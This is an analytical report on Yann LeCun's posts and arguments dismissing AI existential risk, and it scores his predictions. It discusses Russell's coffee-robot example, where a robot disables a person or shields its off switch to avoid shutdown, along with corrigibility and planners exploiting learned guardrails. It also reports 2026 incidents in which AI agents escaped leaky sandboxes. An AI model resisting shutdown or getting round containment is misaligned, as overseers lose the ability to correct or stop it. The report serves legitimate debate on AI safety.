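# Yann LeCun's public posts on AI: his case against existential risk, and which of his calls held up

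## Who Yann LeCun is and what he posts

Yann LeCun (born 1960) is a French-American computer scientist and a professor at New York University. He is also the executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded after twelve years at Meta. He holds a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. Among AI scientists, he is the best-known opponent of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. He argues against it mostly in short posts on X, Threads, LinkedIn and Facebook, and in interviews where he repeats the same arguments.

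LeCun dismisses existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Three other terms come up constantly in his posts. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs. A world model predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a proposed action, such as where a glass will end up if a hand pushes it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run; LeCun usually calls these models "open source". He thinks that LLMs alone will not reach human-level AI, that world models are the better approach, and that governments should not restrict open-weight models.

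### From check readers to Meta

LeCun earned an engineering diploma in Paris in 1983 and a doctorate in 1987. During the doctorate he proposed an early form of backpropagation, the method for calculating how each weight in a neural network should change to reduce its errors. He spent a year in Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher under Geoffrey Hinton, then joined Bell Labs in New Jersey in 1988.

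His main contribution from those years is the convolutional neural network. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so what it learns about a pen stroke in one corner also works in the others. Later layers combine what earlier layers found, going from strokes to loops to whole digits. LeCun was the first to train one on images of handwritten digits, according to ACM (2019), the computing society that gives the Turing Award. Cash machines soon used the technology to read the numbers on checks, Quartz reported, and it became the standard method of image recognition.

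Neural networks were out of favour for much of this time. By the early 2000s LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among a small group that had stuck with them despite scepticism from colleagues. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, which ACM announced in March 2019. This history may explain why LeCun would be comfortable in a minority. In December 2024 an account in his name on the network Bluesky thanked Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, for listing the ways LeCun had been right against "the prevalent ideas of the time", including on the limits of LLMs.

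Hinton and Bengio have much the same background as LeCun but came to the opposite view of the danger. LeCun trained under Hinton, worked with Bengio at Bell Labs from the early 1990s, and later co-directed a research programme with him. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. Evidently, neither knowing how neural networks work nor having won the prize settles how dangerous AI is.

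Mark Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013 to set up Facebook AI Research (FAIR). LeCun became chief AI scientist later than many short accounts suggest. PPC Land (2026), for example, says he held the title for all twelve years. Quartz reported in January 2018 that he was giving up the running of FAIR to become chief AI scientist, while Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, took charge of AI across the company. LeCun objected that the management change was already several months old, as Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* noted. Dartmouth's biography, *Yann LeCun*, is consistent with both accounts, listing him as director of FAIR from 2013 to 2017 and chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025.

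The two reports from 2018 differ on whether LeCun's new job included AI evangelism, though he did a great deal of it. Quartz reported that he was "quite happy" to hand over the role of AI evangelist for the company, along with the management of more than a hundred researchers. Analytics India Magazine reported that he listed external "evangelism" among his new duties.

LeCun told colleagues in a memo on 19 November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, dates the confirmation to 18 November, but Bloomberg had the memo and published its report on the 19th. Meta was turning towards more powerful LLMs at the time, under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang (Smith, 2025).

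### AMI Labs

AMI stands for Advanced Machine Intelligence, the name LeCun had already given his research programme at Meta and New York University. The company wants to build AI around world models, partly through LeCun's JEPA design, which learns by predicting abstract representations instead of pixels or words. In December 2025 he was looking for €500 million. On 10 March 2026, when the company was less than three months old, AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced that it had raised $1.03 billion. Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office co-led the round. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) gave the valuation as $3.5 billion before the new money.

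LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), had only about a dozen employees, spread over Paris, New York, Singapore and Montreal, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. LeCun does not run it day to day. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health-technology company Nabla, which will get first access to AMI's models. Cathay Capital, one of the investors, names four more co-founders in *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution*: Saining Xie as chief science officer, Pascale Fung as head of research and innovation, Michael Rabbat for world models and Laurent Solly as chief operating officer. Meta did not invest, though both companies expected a partnership.

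### The accounts

LeCun had about 1.2 million followers on X in mid-2026. X is important to him because AI researchers and executives gathered there when it was still Twitter, and most of them stayed. He can contradict another researcher there in front of their colleagues. Threads, Meta's rival service, had more daily mobile users in January 2026 (141.5 million, against 125 million for X), according to figures in Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026).

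He uses his other accounts somewhat differently, with some overlap. He posts company news on LinkedIn, such as the choice of LeBrun as chief executive. On Threads he has answered questions from ordinary users, sometimes at length and without much diplomacy. He posts big announcements everywhere. For example, when he left Meta, the BBC's *Why an AI 'godfather' is quitting Meta after 12 years* drew on his Threads post, The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* drew on LinkedIn, and LexisNexis' *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup* quoted his Facebook page.

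LeCun seems to have added accounts on new platforms without closing any of his main ones. He was posting on X several times a day in autumn 2023 and quarrelling with Elon Musk there in May 2024. The Bluesky account in his name looks like an experiment, since a copy made in November 2025 has posts only from November and December 2024, including a photograph of the Whirlpool Galaxy taken from a New Jersey backyard.

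A collection of his X posts from autumn 2023, hosted on the AI platform Hugging Face, gives a good idea of his style. It includes like counts and the posts he was answering. A large share are verdicts of a few words on someone else's post, such as "Exactly", "Interesting list" and "Not a bad set of tenets". Some announce a talk or share a new paper from FAIR. He corrects typos in separate posts, using programmers' notation for swapping one word for another. The most popular posts are compact arguments. In one, he begins by observing that a human would need 20,000 years to read the text LLMs train on. It drew about 8,000 likes, while a one-line verdict typically drew a few hundred.

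Most of that collection concerns AI, with occasional complaints about American health insurance, gun deaths and voters who think a strong economy is weak. By 2026 he may have been posting more about politics than AI. A program that classified 35 of his posts from June 2026 put most of them under US politics. The sample is small, covers one month and relies on a program's judgement, so it can't support a percentage. It does suggest that people who follow LeCun for his views on AI now see many posts on other subjects, and that people who know him from the news see a heavily filtered selection.

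The press chooses which of LeCun's posts to report, and it picks up even minor ones. On 1 February 2026 he wrote "I use Gemini" on LinkedIn, with a smiling face, and PPC Land treated the post as a significant endorsement of Google's model. On Threads, while still at Meta, he answered a user who had asked about Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. LeCun wrote that Amodei "is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'" (artificial general intelligence). "Doomer" is his usual word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. He offered two explanations, dishonesty or a superiority complex, and The Decoder based its article *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* on the reply.

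LeCun then repeats the same material in interviews and talks. In autumn 2026 he told Forlini in New York that Amodei was "completely deluded", a shorter version of his Threads reply. In 2023 he predicted that the next leap would need a new architecture, and he repeated this on a podcast in 2025 and at the RAISE conference in July 2026. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that at RAISE he presented LLMs as a dead end and AMI Labs as the alternative. Ten articles quoting LeCun on a subject may therefore all be repeating one claim.

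### Whose interests

Critics have long said that LeCun's opinions suit whoever pays him. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models while its main competitors kept theirs private, so any rule against open-weight models would have hurt Meta more than them. LeCun campaigned against such rules from an account that also advertised Meta's releases. When he mocked Musk's AI company on X in May 2024, Musk replied that LeCun was "just following orders", according to Gizmodo. LeCun had just told another user that he was a scientist, not a business or product person.

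The crude version of the charge does not fit the record very well. In 2025, while Meta was still paying him and betting heavily on LLMs, LeCun told a podcast that scaling them would not produce human-level AI, which did not help his employer. His view of the danger also did not shift when he changed jobs. In 2023 he called talk of AI catastrophe a science-fiction fantasy, and in October 2026, ten months after leaving Meta, he told Forlini much the same. The record does not rule out a subtler version, that Meta had every reason to give a prominent job to a man who sincerely held these opinions and to be relaxed about how often he aired them.

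Since March 2026 LeCun has had a more direct financial interest of his own. Investors valued his company, AMI Labs, at $3.5 billion on the premise that LLMs are not enough. If they are enough, the company loses much of its reason to exist. Its launch statement also promises systems that are "controllable and safe", so it benefits when customers doubt that LLMs are controllable or safe. LeCun held his view of LLMs years before he had a company to sell, so the belief more likely led to the business than the reverse, but changing his mind now would be very expensive for him.

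Some of LeCun's other investments depend on LLMs. He was an early investor in Perplexity, whose product runs on them, and in Groq, which designs chips for running them and later made a $20 billion deal with Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun’s second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*. The Perplexity stake is also a reason to give Srinivas's tribute somewhat less weight. In July 2026 LeCun launched a venture fund, Extelligence Invest, and left it within hours. Sifted covered the episode that week in *Yann LeCun launched a new VC fund — then quit. What happened?* (2026). The next month he became a partner in another fund, 224 Ventures, which backs young AI companies. He therefore stands to make money from both LLMs and their replacement, though he has put his name and most of his argument behind AMI Labs.

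### How to judge a call

None of this shows whether he is right. To assess that, this report looks at his calls, meaning dated claims specific enough to check. A call has held up if events by December 2026 matched its wording, and has failed if they contradicted it. It is undecided if its deadline has not arrived or the evidence is still mixed. A claim is untestable if no event could count against it. In 2023, for example, LeCun wrote that the leaders of at least one industry laboratory believed human-level AI was not "just around the corner" and would "take a while". He gave no number of years, so almost any later date would fit.

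The wording and date of LeCun's posts affect how they should be scored, sometimes in his favour. A 2023 post about what "current LLMs" cannot do is a claim about the models of 2023, so a better model in 2026 does not refute it. When LeCun says that AI will not reach human level "just by scaling LLMs", he could still be right if an LLM with something important added reaches it. Anyone scoring that claim has to decide which additions count as important before looking at the results.

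The exact wording of LeCun's posts is hard to get. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun's Twitter/X Profile* warns that people can read the profile only live on the site, not as a fixed page. The Hugging Face collection keeps many posts but cuts the long ones off, often just where a qualification begins. For example, a post praising the safety of Waymo's driverless cars breaks off partway through his list of their limitations. In 2023 LeCun also complained of a fake account on X with one extra letter in its name. Some of his sentences come from other people. His statement that there "isn't a shred of evidence" of a fundamental shift in safety repeats, almost word for word, the opening of the post he was sharing.

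The wording of a call should therefore come from the post itself or a reliable transcript, not from a headline, even on a good article. In the headline above Forlini's interview, LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the article, he uses those words about recent incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments. He says he isn't worried "at all" about extinction.

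## Why he says AI will not threaten humanity, and the objections

LeCun said that machines would "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent" in a talk that members of the forum LessWrong discussed under the title *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. He denies that this would endanger humanity, for four reasons. Nobody has a design for human-level AI yet, so the debate is premature. Intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Engineers will build in objectives and guardrails that keep the machines safe. And progress will be gradual enough for people to correct their mistakes.

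He uses these arguments as fallbacks for one another, so refuting one doesn't refute his whole case. But they also depend on each other, since imperfect guardrails are acceptable only if people have time to fix them.

### No design, so no debate yet

In autumn 2019 LeCun argued at length on Facebook with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Bengio acted as a kind of moderator. The transcript is titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun wrote that until someone had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous AI of non-trivial intelligence, they were "arguing about the sex of angels", a proverbial pointless dispute.

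He used the same phrase on Twitter in April 2023, and that spring he compared AI safety debates to discussions of airliner safety in 1890. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had just resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI, wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that they first needed the beginnings of a design for something smarter than a house cat.

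Russell replied in 2019 that his worry applied to any system that optimises a fixed objective, regardless of its design. Nearly all AI at the time fit that description. If the objective is wrong, pursuing it more effectively makes things worse, and people can see this without knowing how a future machine would do so. Similarly, someone in 1890 could have said with confidence that an airliner falling out of the sky would be dangerous, without knowing how to design its safety systems.

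LeCun says it is too early to assess the dangers of human-level AI, yet in the same Facebook thread he says that controlling it will be "much, much easier" than controlling people. If it is too early to judge the dangers because no design exists yet, it should also be too early to judge how easy control will be. He can still argue that people who want to restrict research now should have more than speculation to support them. That is a reasonable argument against a ban but a weak one against safety research, which Bengio was already defending in 2019 as worth starting early.

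LeCun's house-cat comparison is hard to check because he never specified which tasks he meant, and the answer depends on whether they are intellectual or physical. In Seoul on 12 October 2026 he acknowledged that AI could prove theorems and pass professional exams, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). He added that robots still struggled with household chores that a ten-year-old can do without training.

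In 2019 LeCun told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said engineers trained a system in advance and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective", so it could not spontaneously deviate. This was a fair description of AI at the time, but by 2026 companies were running agents that worked out their own steps towards a goal, sometimes with unwelcome results, so this reason for postponing the debate no longer holds.

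### Intelligence without a desire to dominate

The Facebook argument began under a link to "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article LeCun had written for *Scientific American* with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that intelligence alone does not generate a drive for domination, "any more than horns do", and that people confuse the two because they go together in humans. In their account, evolution gave our ancestors a survival instinct and a taste for status, but AI has not evolved, so it will have neither unless someone builds them in.

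LeCun has since made the point more bluntly, arguing in one post that humans would remain the "apex species" even after AI surpassed them, because the smartest people are not the ones who dominate the rest. In another, he wrote that machines would have to be "specifically designed" to take over, and that engineers would obviously design them not to.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to resent its makers, but Russell was making a different argument. He argued that capable agents with very different goals arrive at the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. His example was a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. He set it up as a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that change its situation, and some situations earn a reward.

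Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point. A person nearby has some probability *p* of switching the robot off before it reaches the coffee. The robot has a button that switches off the person.

- If the robot ignores the button, it expects 1 − *p* points.
- If it presses the button, it expects 1 point.

However small *p* is, pressing the button is better, because the robot can't fetch the coffee if it is off. The robot doesn't hate anyone or want power, and it has no survival instinct.

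LeCun said he understood this, but that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them such objectives. He made five points. The robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. Nobody sensible would leave safeguards out of the objective. Engineers could add new terms to the objective if the machine behaved unexpectedly. Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, much as a virus can kill a person. And a second machine, built only to stop the first, would win given similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists.

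The second point is the important one, and it does fix Russell's example. If the robot loses *C* points for harming someone, pressing the button is worth 1 − *C*. As long as *C* is bigger than *p*, the robot leaves the person alone. LeCun compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. They would, but there is no reason to build cars without brakes.

But the penalty covers only what its author thought of. Zador suggested, meaning to be reassuring, that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell pointed out that he wanted to prevent that too. A robot that shields its switch harms nobody, so it incurs no penalty and gets its full point, but people can no longer turn it off. Someone could add a penalty for shielding the switch, then for hiding, then for making copies. Richard Mallah, another participant,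 said there were too many such caveats to write each one into an objective.

LeCun's other points are weaker. A robot with a finite errand has no reason to preserve itself once the errand is done, but people also give machines open-ended tasks, such as making money on the stock market, the example that started the thread. The guardian machine also needs a correct objective. Bengio, trying to sum up Russell's side, worried that armed defenders could be misaligned too. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than soldiers and would have jurisdiction only over AI.

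LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired drives, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. But animals don't plan very far ahead, so their behavior is less reassuring about a machine built to search for the best plan it can find.

Russell's example shows that an AI can behave dangerously without wanting to dominate, but not how often real systems will behave like the robot. Researchers later found that, in many such models, most possible rewards make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, and being switched off removes nearly all of them. But real training rarely produces an optimal agent, so how likely real systems are to behave this way is an empirical question. LeCun's claim that takeover must be deliberately designed is therefore too strong. Even if he is right that intelligence and ambition are separate,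 that does little to show that AI is safe.

### What objective-driven AI is supposed to guarantee

To address the problem of safeguards, LeCun proposes a type of machine he calls objective-driven AI, which he described in a 2022 paper and is now trying to build. It chooses actions by optimising explicit objectives while it runs. If Russell's robot worked this way, it would fetch coffee roughly as follows.

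1. It estimates the present state of the room, including the cup, the kettle and a child on the floor.
2. It proposes a sequence of actions.
3. Its world model predicts the state of the room after each action.
4. A cost module scores the predicted states. One part of the score measures how far the robot is from delivering the coffee. Other parts, the guardrails, add a cost for things like moving fast near a person.
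5. The robot searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost.
6. It carries out the first step, looks again and repeats the process.

Developers usually make chatbots safer by further training, which makes bad answers less likely, but an unusual request may still produce one. LeCun's machine would check every plan against its guardrails before acting, whatever the request. This is what he means when he says the design can guarantee that a system satisfies its objectives. Some guardrails would be fixed, while others would be trainable so that the people in charge could teach the machine good behaviour without rewriting its code, as he proposed in 2019.

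If the search works, the guarantee covers only the plan's score, not what happens in the room. If the world model fails to predict that the child will stand up, the robot can choose a plan that looks safe but isn't. If the guardrails omit an important harm, the robot has no reason to avoid it. And if a guardrail is only one cost among several, a big enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it, as in the coffee example when *C* is smaller than *p*.

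LeCun had this argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Twitter in April 2023. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. LeCun said that optimising objectives at run time would align a system's behaviour with its objectives. He said the objectives would still have to be aligned with human values, but that this was easier than Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted a sufficiently intelligent machine would pursue its objectives well. He considered aligning those objectives with human values to be the whole problem.

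LeCun then said that humanity had long set objectives for superhuman entities, and that today this was called corporate law. Yudkowsky objected that corporations consist of human beings, so they start out with roughly human values, and that they are not very superhuman. He said it wasn't clear that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann "for brilliance in every dimension". LeCun answered that a slight error in the objectives would not lead to human extinction, and that it was dangerous to tell people it would. The exchange became quite personal after that.

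The comparison with corporations is worse for LeCun than he seems to think. The East India Company raised its own armies and ruled much of India before Parliament got it under control. In 2019 Russell had already given him the example of fossil-fuel companies, which pursued profit as a fixed objective and outmanoeuvred the people trying to restrain them. LeCun conceded in the Facebook thread that control of corporations and governments "occasionally fails", and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. After many failures, law now works fairly well on corporations most of the time. But it works partly because the state is stronger than the company, and the state may not be stronger than a superintelligence.

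His better argument is that engineers can change a machine's objectives directly, whereas society can influence people only from outside, through education and punishment. Bengio agreed that this was a real advantage. But it depends on the machine allowing the change. A robot with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being reprogrammed to make tea or being switched off, since either would stop it from fetching coffee. Designers would have to make the machine accept correction, a property researchers call corrigibility, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably for a machine more capable than its designers.

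Bengio also raised a technical problem with learned guardrails. LeCun had suggested that if AI became too clever for people to set its objectives, other AI could set them, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real images from those produced by another program, the generator. Bengio pointed out that if you freeze the discriminator and keep training the generator against it, the generator settles on a single kind of output that the discriminator accepts as real. A planner searching hard for actions that score well on its objectives could similarly find the cases where a learned guardrail is wrong, so LeCun's design would need guardrails that hold up against its own search.

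LeCun wants to give AI the right goals, but Bengio has since come to think it would be safer without any. He founded the non-profit LawZero, which is working towards an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. People would then have to find a way to get useful work out of such an AI. LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

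LeCun's guardrail claim is testable in principle. Someone could build an objective-driven system, give it tasks that reward breaking a guardrail, and count how often it breaks one. Until AMI Labs or someone else runs this test on a capable system, the guarantee applies only to the design on paper.

### Turbojets and the hard takeoff

LeCun's favourite comparison for AI safety is the turbojet. Engineers built jet engines without first proving them safe, then found out how they failed and improved them until flying became extremely reliable. In 2023 he said every technology develops this way: a prototype, a small trial, a limited release, repairs, and then wide use under government safety standards. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

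The comparison holds only if failures are small and come early. A crashed airliner kills a few hundred people, and investigators can recover the wreckage and ground the rest of the fleet. Yudkowsky and others fear a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI too fast for people to correct mistakes. In that case, people might not get a chance to learn from the first serious failure.

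In spring 2023 LeCun called a hard takeoff "utterly impossible". He argued in Seoul that AI advances gradually in many different fields, so no superhuman machine can suddenly appear and take control. The uneven progress so far fits this description better than a sudden leap in everything at once. But AI doesn't need to be good at household chores to speed up AI research, and a jump confined to research and programming could be enough to cause trouble. LeCun also says that nobody has a design for such a machine yet, so he could defend calling a hard takeoff "very unlikely", but not ruling it out for every future design.

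This prediction also can't quite be confirmed. A hard takeoff would prove it wrong, but after any number of years without one, we would know only that it hadn't happened yet.

LeCun also told Yudkowsky that, at worst, people would fail to find a way of making such systems safe and would then not deploy them. This assumes they would notice the problem and be willing to stop. Russell had given him a counterexample in 2019, after LeCun cited his employer, Facebook, as evidence that companies correct bad objectives, because it no longer maximised clicks or time spent in the app. Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people and had discovered the mistake afterwards.

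LeCun called this unremarkable because side effects emerge and people fix them. By the end of the thread, the two sides were closer than they sounded. LeCun agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective and that objectives must therefore be changeable. He doubted only that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio's last comment was that greater power makes mistakes more damaging and leaves less time to react. LeCun and Russell disagreed as much about how much risk to accept as about AI. Bengio suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not.

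In June 2023, Kahn (2023) reported on LeCun's dismissal of such fears in Paris in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*. That same month, at the Munk Debate in Toronto, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended it. About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and a slightly smaller majority still did at the end. LeCun and Mitchell won because the Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains votes, but the swing was only a few percentage points.

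### The agents that got out

In 2026 there were actual incidents to test the argument against. AI agents escaped companies' test environments, and in July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the platform that hosts the collection of LeCun's posts. In September Bengio told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, and named autonomous agents as the central threat. The same month, Hinton warned that even without a malicious user, AI might derive subgoals that made it want to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

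"Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini. He said they should have been in sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. In Seoul he again blamed flawed safeguards, which he said better architecture and engineering could fix.

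This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the agents rebelled. But Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what its owner asked. It is dangerous because it pursues its task by means nobody wanted and gets past a barrier too weak to stop it. By LeCun's own account, the agents did roughly the same, so he has conceded that this can happen even though he rejects Russell's conclusion.

In 2019 LeCun asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. Yet he considers test environments built by some of the best-funded AI companies in the world horribly designed, even though those companies have staff who worry about this professionally. Calling such failures preventable is therefore not very reassuring, because most industrial accidents are preventable too, and investigators usually find that somebody knew how to prevent them.

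LeCun has two fair replies. First, the agents ran on language models, not on objective-driven AI, so their behaviour is not direct evidence about his own design. Second, nobody died, and people discovered the failures and could repair them, which is how he says safety improves. The incidents count against his confidence that engineers will install adequate safeguards the first time, but modestly support his view that they can correct their mistakes afterwards.

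Whether the damage stays limited depends on why it has been limited so far. LeCun said in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, 박 reported. If that is the reason, the damage has been limited by the models' lack of ability rather than by guardrails, and this protection weakens as models become more capable. LeCun expects more capable models and has raised a billion dollars to build one.

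## Why he says language models are not enough, and how that has fared

LeCun thinks LLMs lack parts that human-level AI needs, and he hopes to build a different kind of machine. In a 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that intelligent behaviour needs four abilities: understanding the physical world, long-term memory, reasoning and planning. He said LLMs have none of these, or have them only in a primitive form, though he called them useful and expected plenty of products to be built on them. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him saying in May 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs".

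He often makes stronger claims. In September 2023 he wrote on X that "Auto-Regressive LLMs can't plan (and can't really reason)". An autoregressive model produces one token (a word or part of one) at a time, basing each on the ones before it. In May 2024 he told the Financial Times that LLMs cannot reason "in any reasonable definition of the term", VentureBeat reported. In April 2026 he said that AI systems were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

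LeCun's stronger statements are about what LLMs can do at all, so a clear counterexample refutes them. His claim about human-level AI is harder to refute, because an LLM could prove many theorems and still fall short of people at something else.

### What a child sees

LeCun's most repeated argument compares an LLM's training text with what a small child sees. In 2024 he put the text at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes by sight, fifty times as much as the LLM.

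By November 2026, DoNews reported, LeCun was using different figures. The training text had grown to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, and he now estimated that the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes a second. Both totals come to about 10¹⁴ bytes, so the child no longer takes in more data than the model. He still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. You can learn more about gravity from a page of a physics textbook than from an afternoon of looking at a wall. His better point is that people rarely write down what everyone already knows. He told a computer vision conference in September 2026 that babies grasp at around nine months, before they can talk, that unsupported objects fall (Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*). This is a good reason to train AI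 on video as well as text, but it doesn't rule out doing so by adding video to a language model.

### How errors add up

His other main argument is mathematical. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of good answers. Suppose also that these errors are independent and that the text never recovers from one. The probability that a text of *n* tokens is still good is then

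(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of error (*e* = 0.01), the chance that an answer is correct is about 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. On these assumptions, an LLM would almost never write anything long and correct.

LeCun told Fridman that treating errors as independent was "a very strong assumption". Assuming that errors are never repaired is at least as strong. If the model catches 99% of its errors immediately, the effective error rate falls to 0.0001 per token, and a text of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of staying right. This only postpones the problem, because at 100,000 tokens the chance is again below 0.01%.

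But a model can also correct a mistake later. If a text that has gone wrong has a probability *r* of recovering at each token, then in the long run it will be on track a fraction *r*/(*e* + *r*) of the time. With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, that is 91%, however long the text gets.

Reasoning models are LLMs that developers have trained, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write out their working before they answer. They often find a mistake in the working and try something else. By late 2026, LLM agents were often finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write far more than 1,000 tokens on such a job, but they also run their code and read the error messages. LeCun's algebra is correct, but it doesn't describe these systems. It is still a fair warning about long tasks where the model gets no sign that it has gone wrong.

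### Predicting representations

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out both objective-driven AI and LeCun's alternative to language models, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). He avoids predicting pixels because so many of them are unpredictable. If a camera pans across a room, no system can know the texture of the carpet about to come into view. LeCun says his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying to learn from pixel prediction and essentially failed.

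JEPA predicts a summary of the next scene instead:

1. One encoder turns what the system has seen into a representation, a list of numbers.
2. A second encoder does the same for what the system has to predict, such as a hidden part of the video.
3. A predictor estimates the second representation from the first. For planning, it also takes a proposed action.
4. The loss is the distance between the estimate and the actual second representation. Training reduces it.

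The encoders can leave out the carpet, since including it would only make the prediction worse. But they can also leave out everything else, so that both give the same numbers for every input. The predictor is then always right, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A system that predicts pixels avoids it because it has to reproduce the picture.

Most JEPA systems have prevented collapse with a collection of tricks. For example, the second encoder may be a copy of the first that is updated slowly instead of being trained directly. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares this work to Whac-A-Mole and proposes replacing the tricks with a single penalty. The penalty pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points spread equally in all directions. Collapsed representations would all sit on one point and incur a large penalty. Checking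 the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so the method projects the cloud onto random lines and tests whether the points on each line follow a bell curve.

This leaves one main setting to choose, the weight of the penalty relative to the prediction loss. Balestriero and LeCun tested the method on more than 60 network designs. The best-known result is 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, using a simple classifier on top of the frozen network. The method makes JEPA easier to train, but recognising images doesn't show that it can plan.

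### From representations to robots

The main test of planning came from Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's movements. The resulting world model is called V-JEPA 2-AC.

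V-JEPA 2-AC follows the same loop as the objective-driven robot fetching coffee, replanning after every action, but its only objective is to minimize the distance between the representation it predicts and that of a picture of the goal. It samples possible actions, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and repeats the sampling around those several times.

Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

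| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

They also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never picked up and placed an object successfully. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that predicting representations is better for planning than predicting pixels, but it doesn't count against LLMs, because neither rival model was an ordinary LLM.

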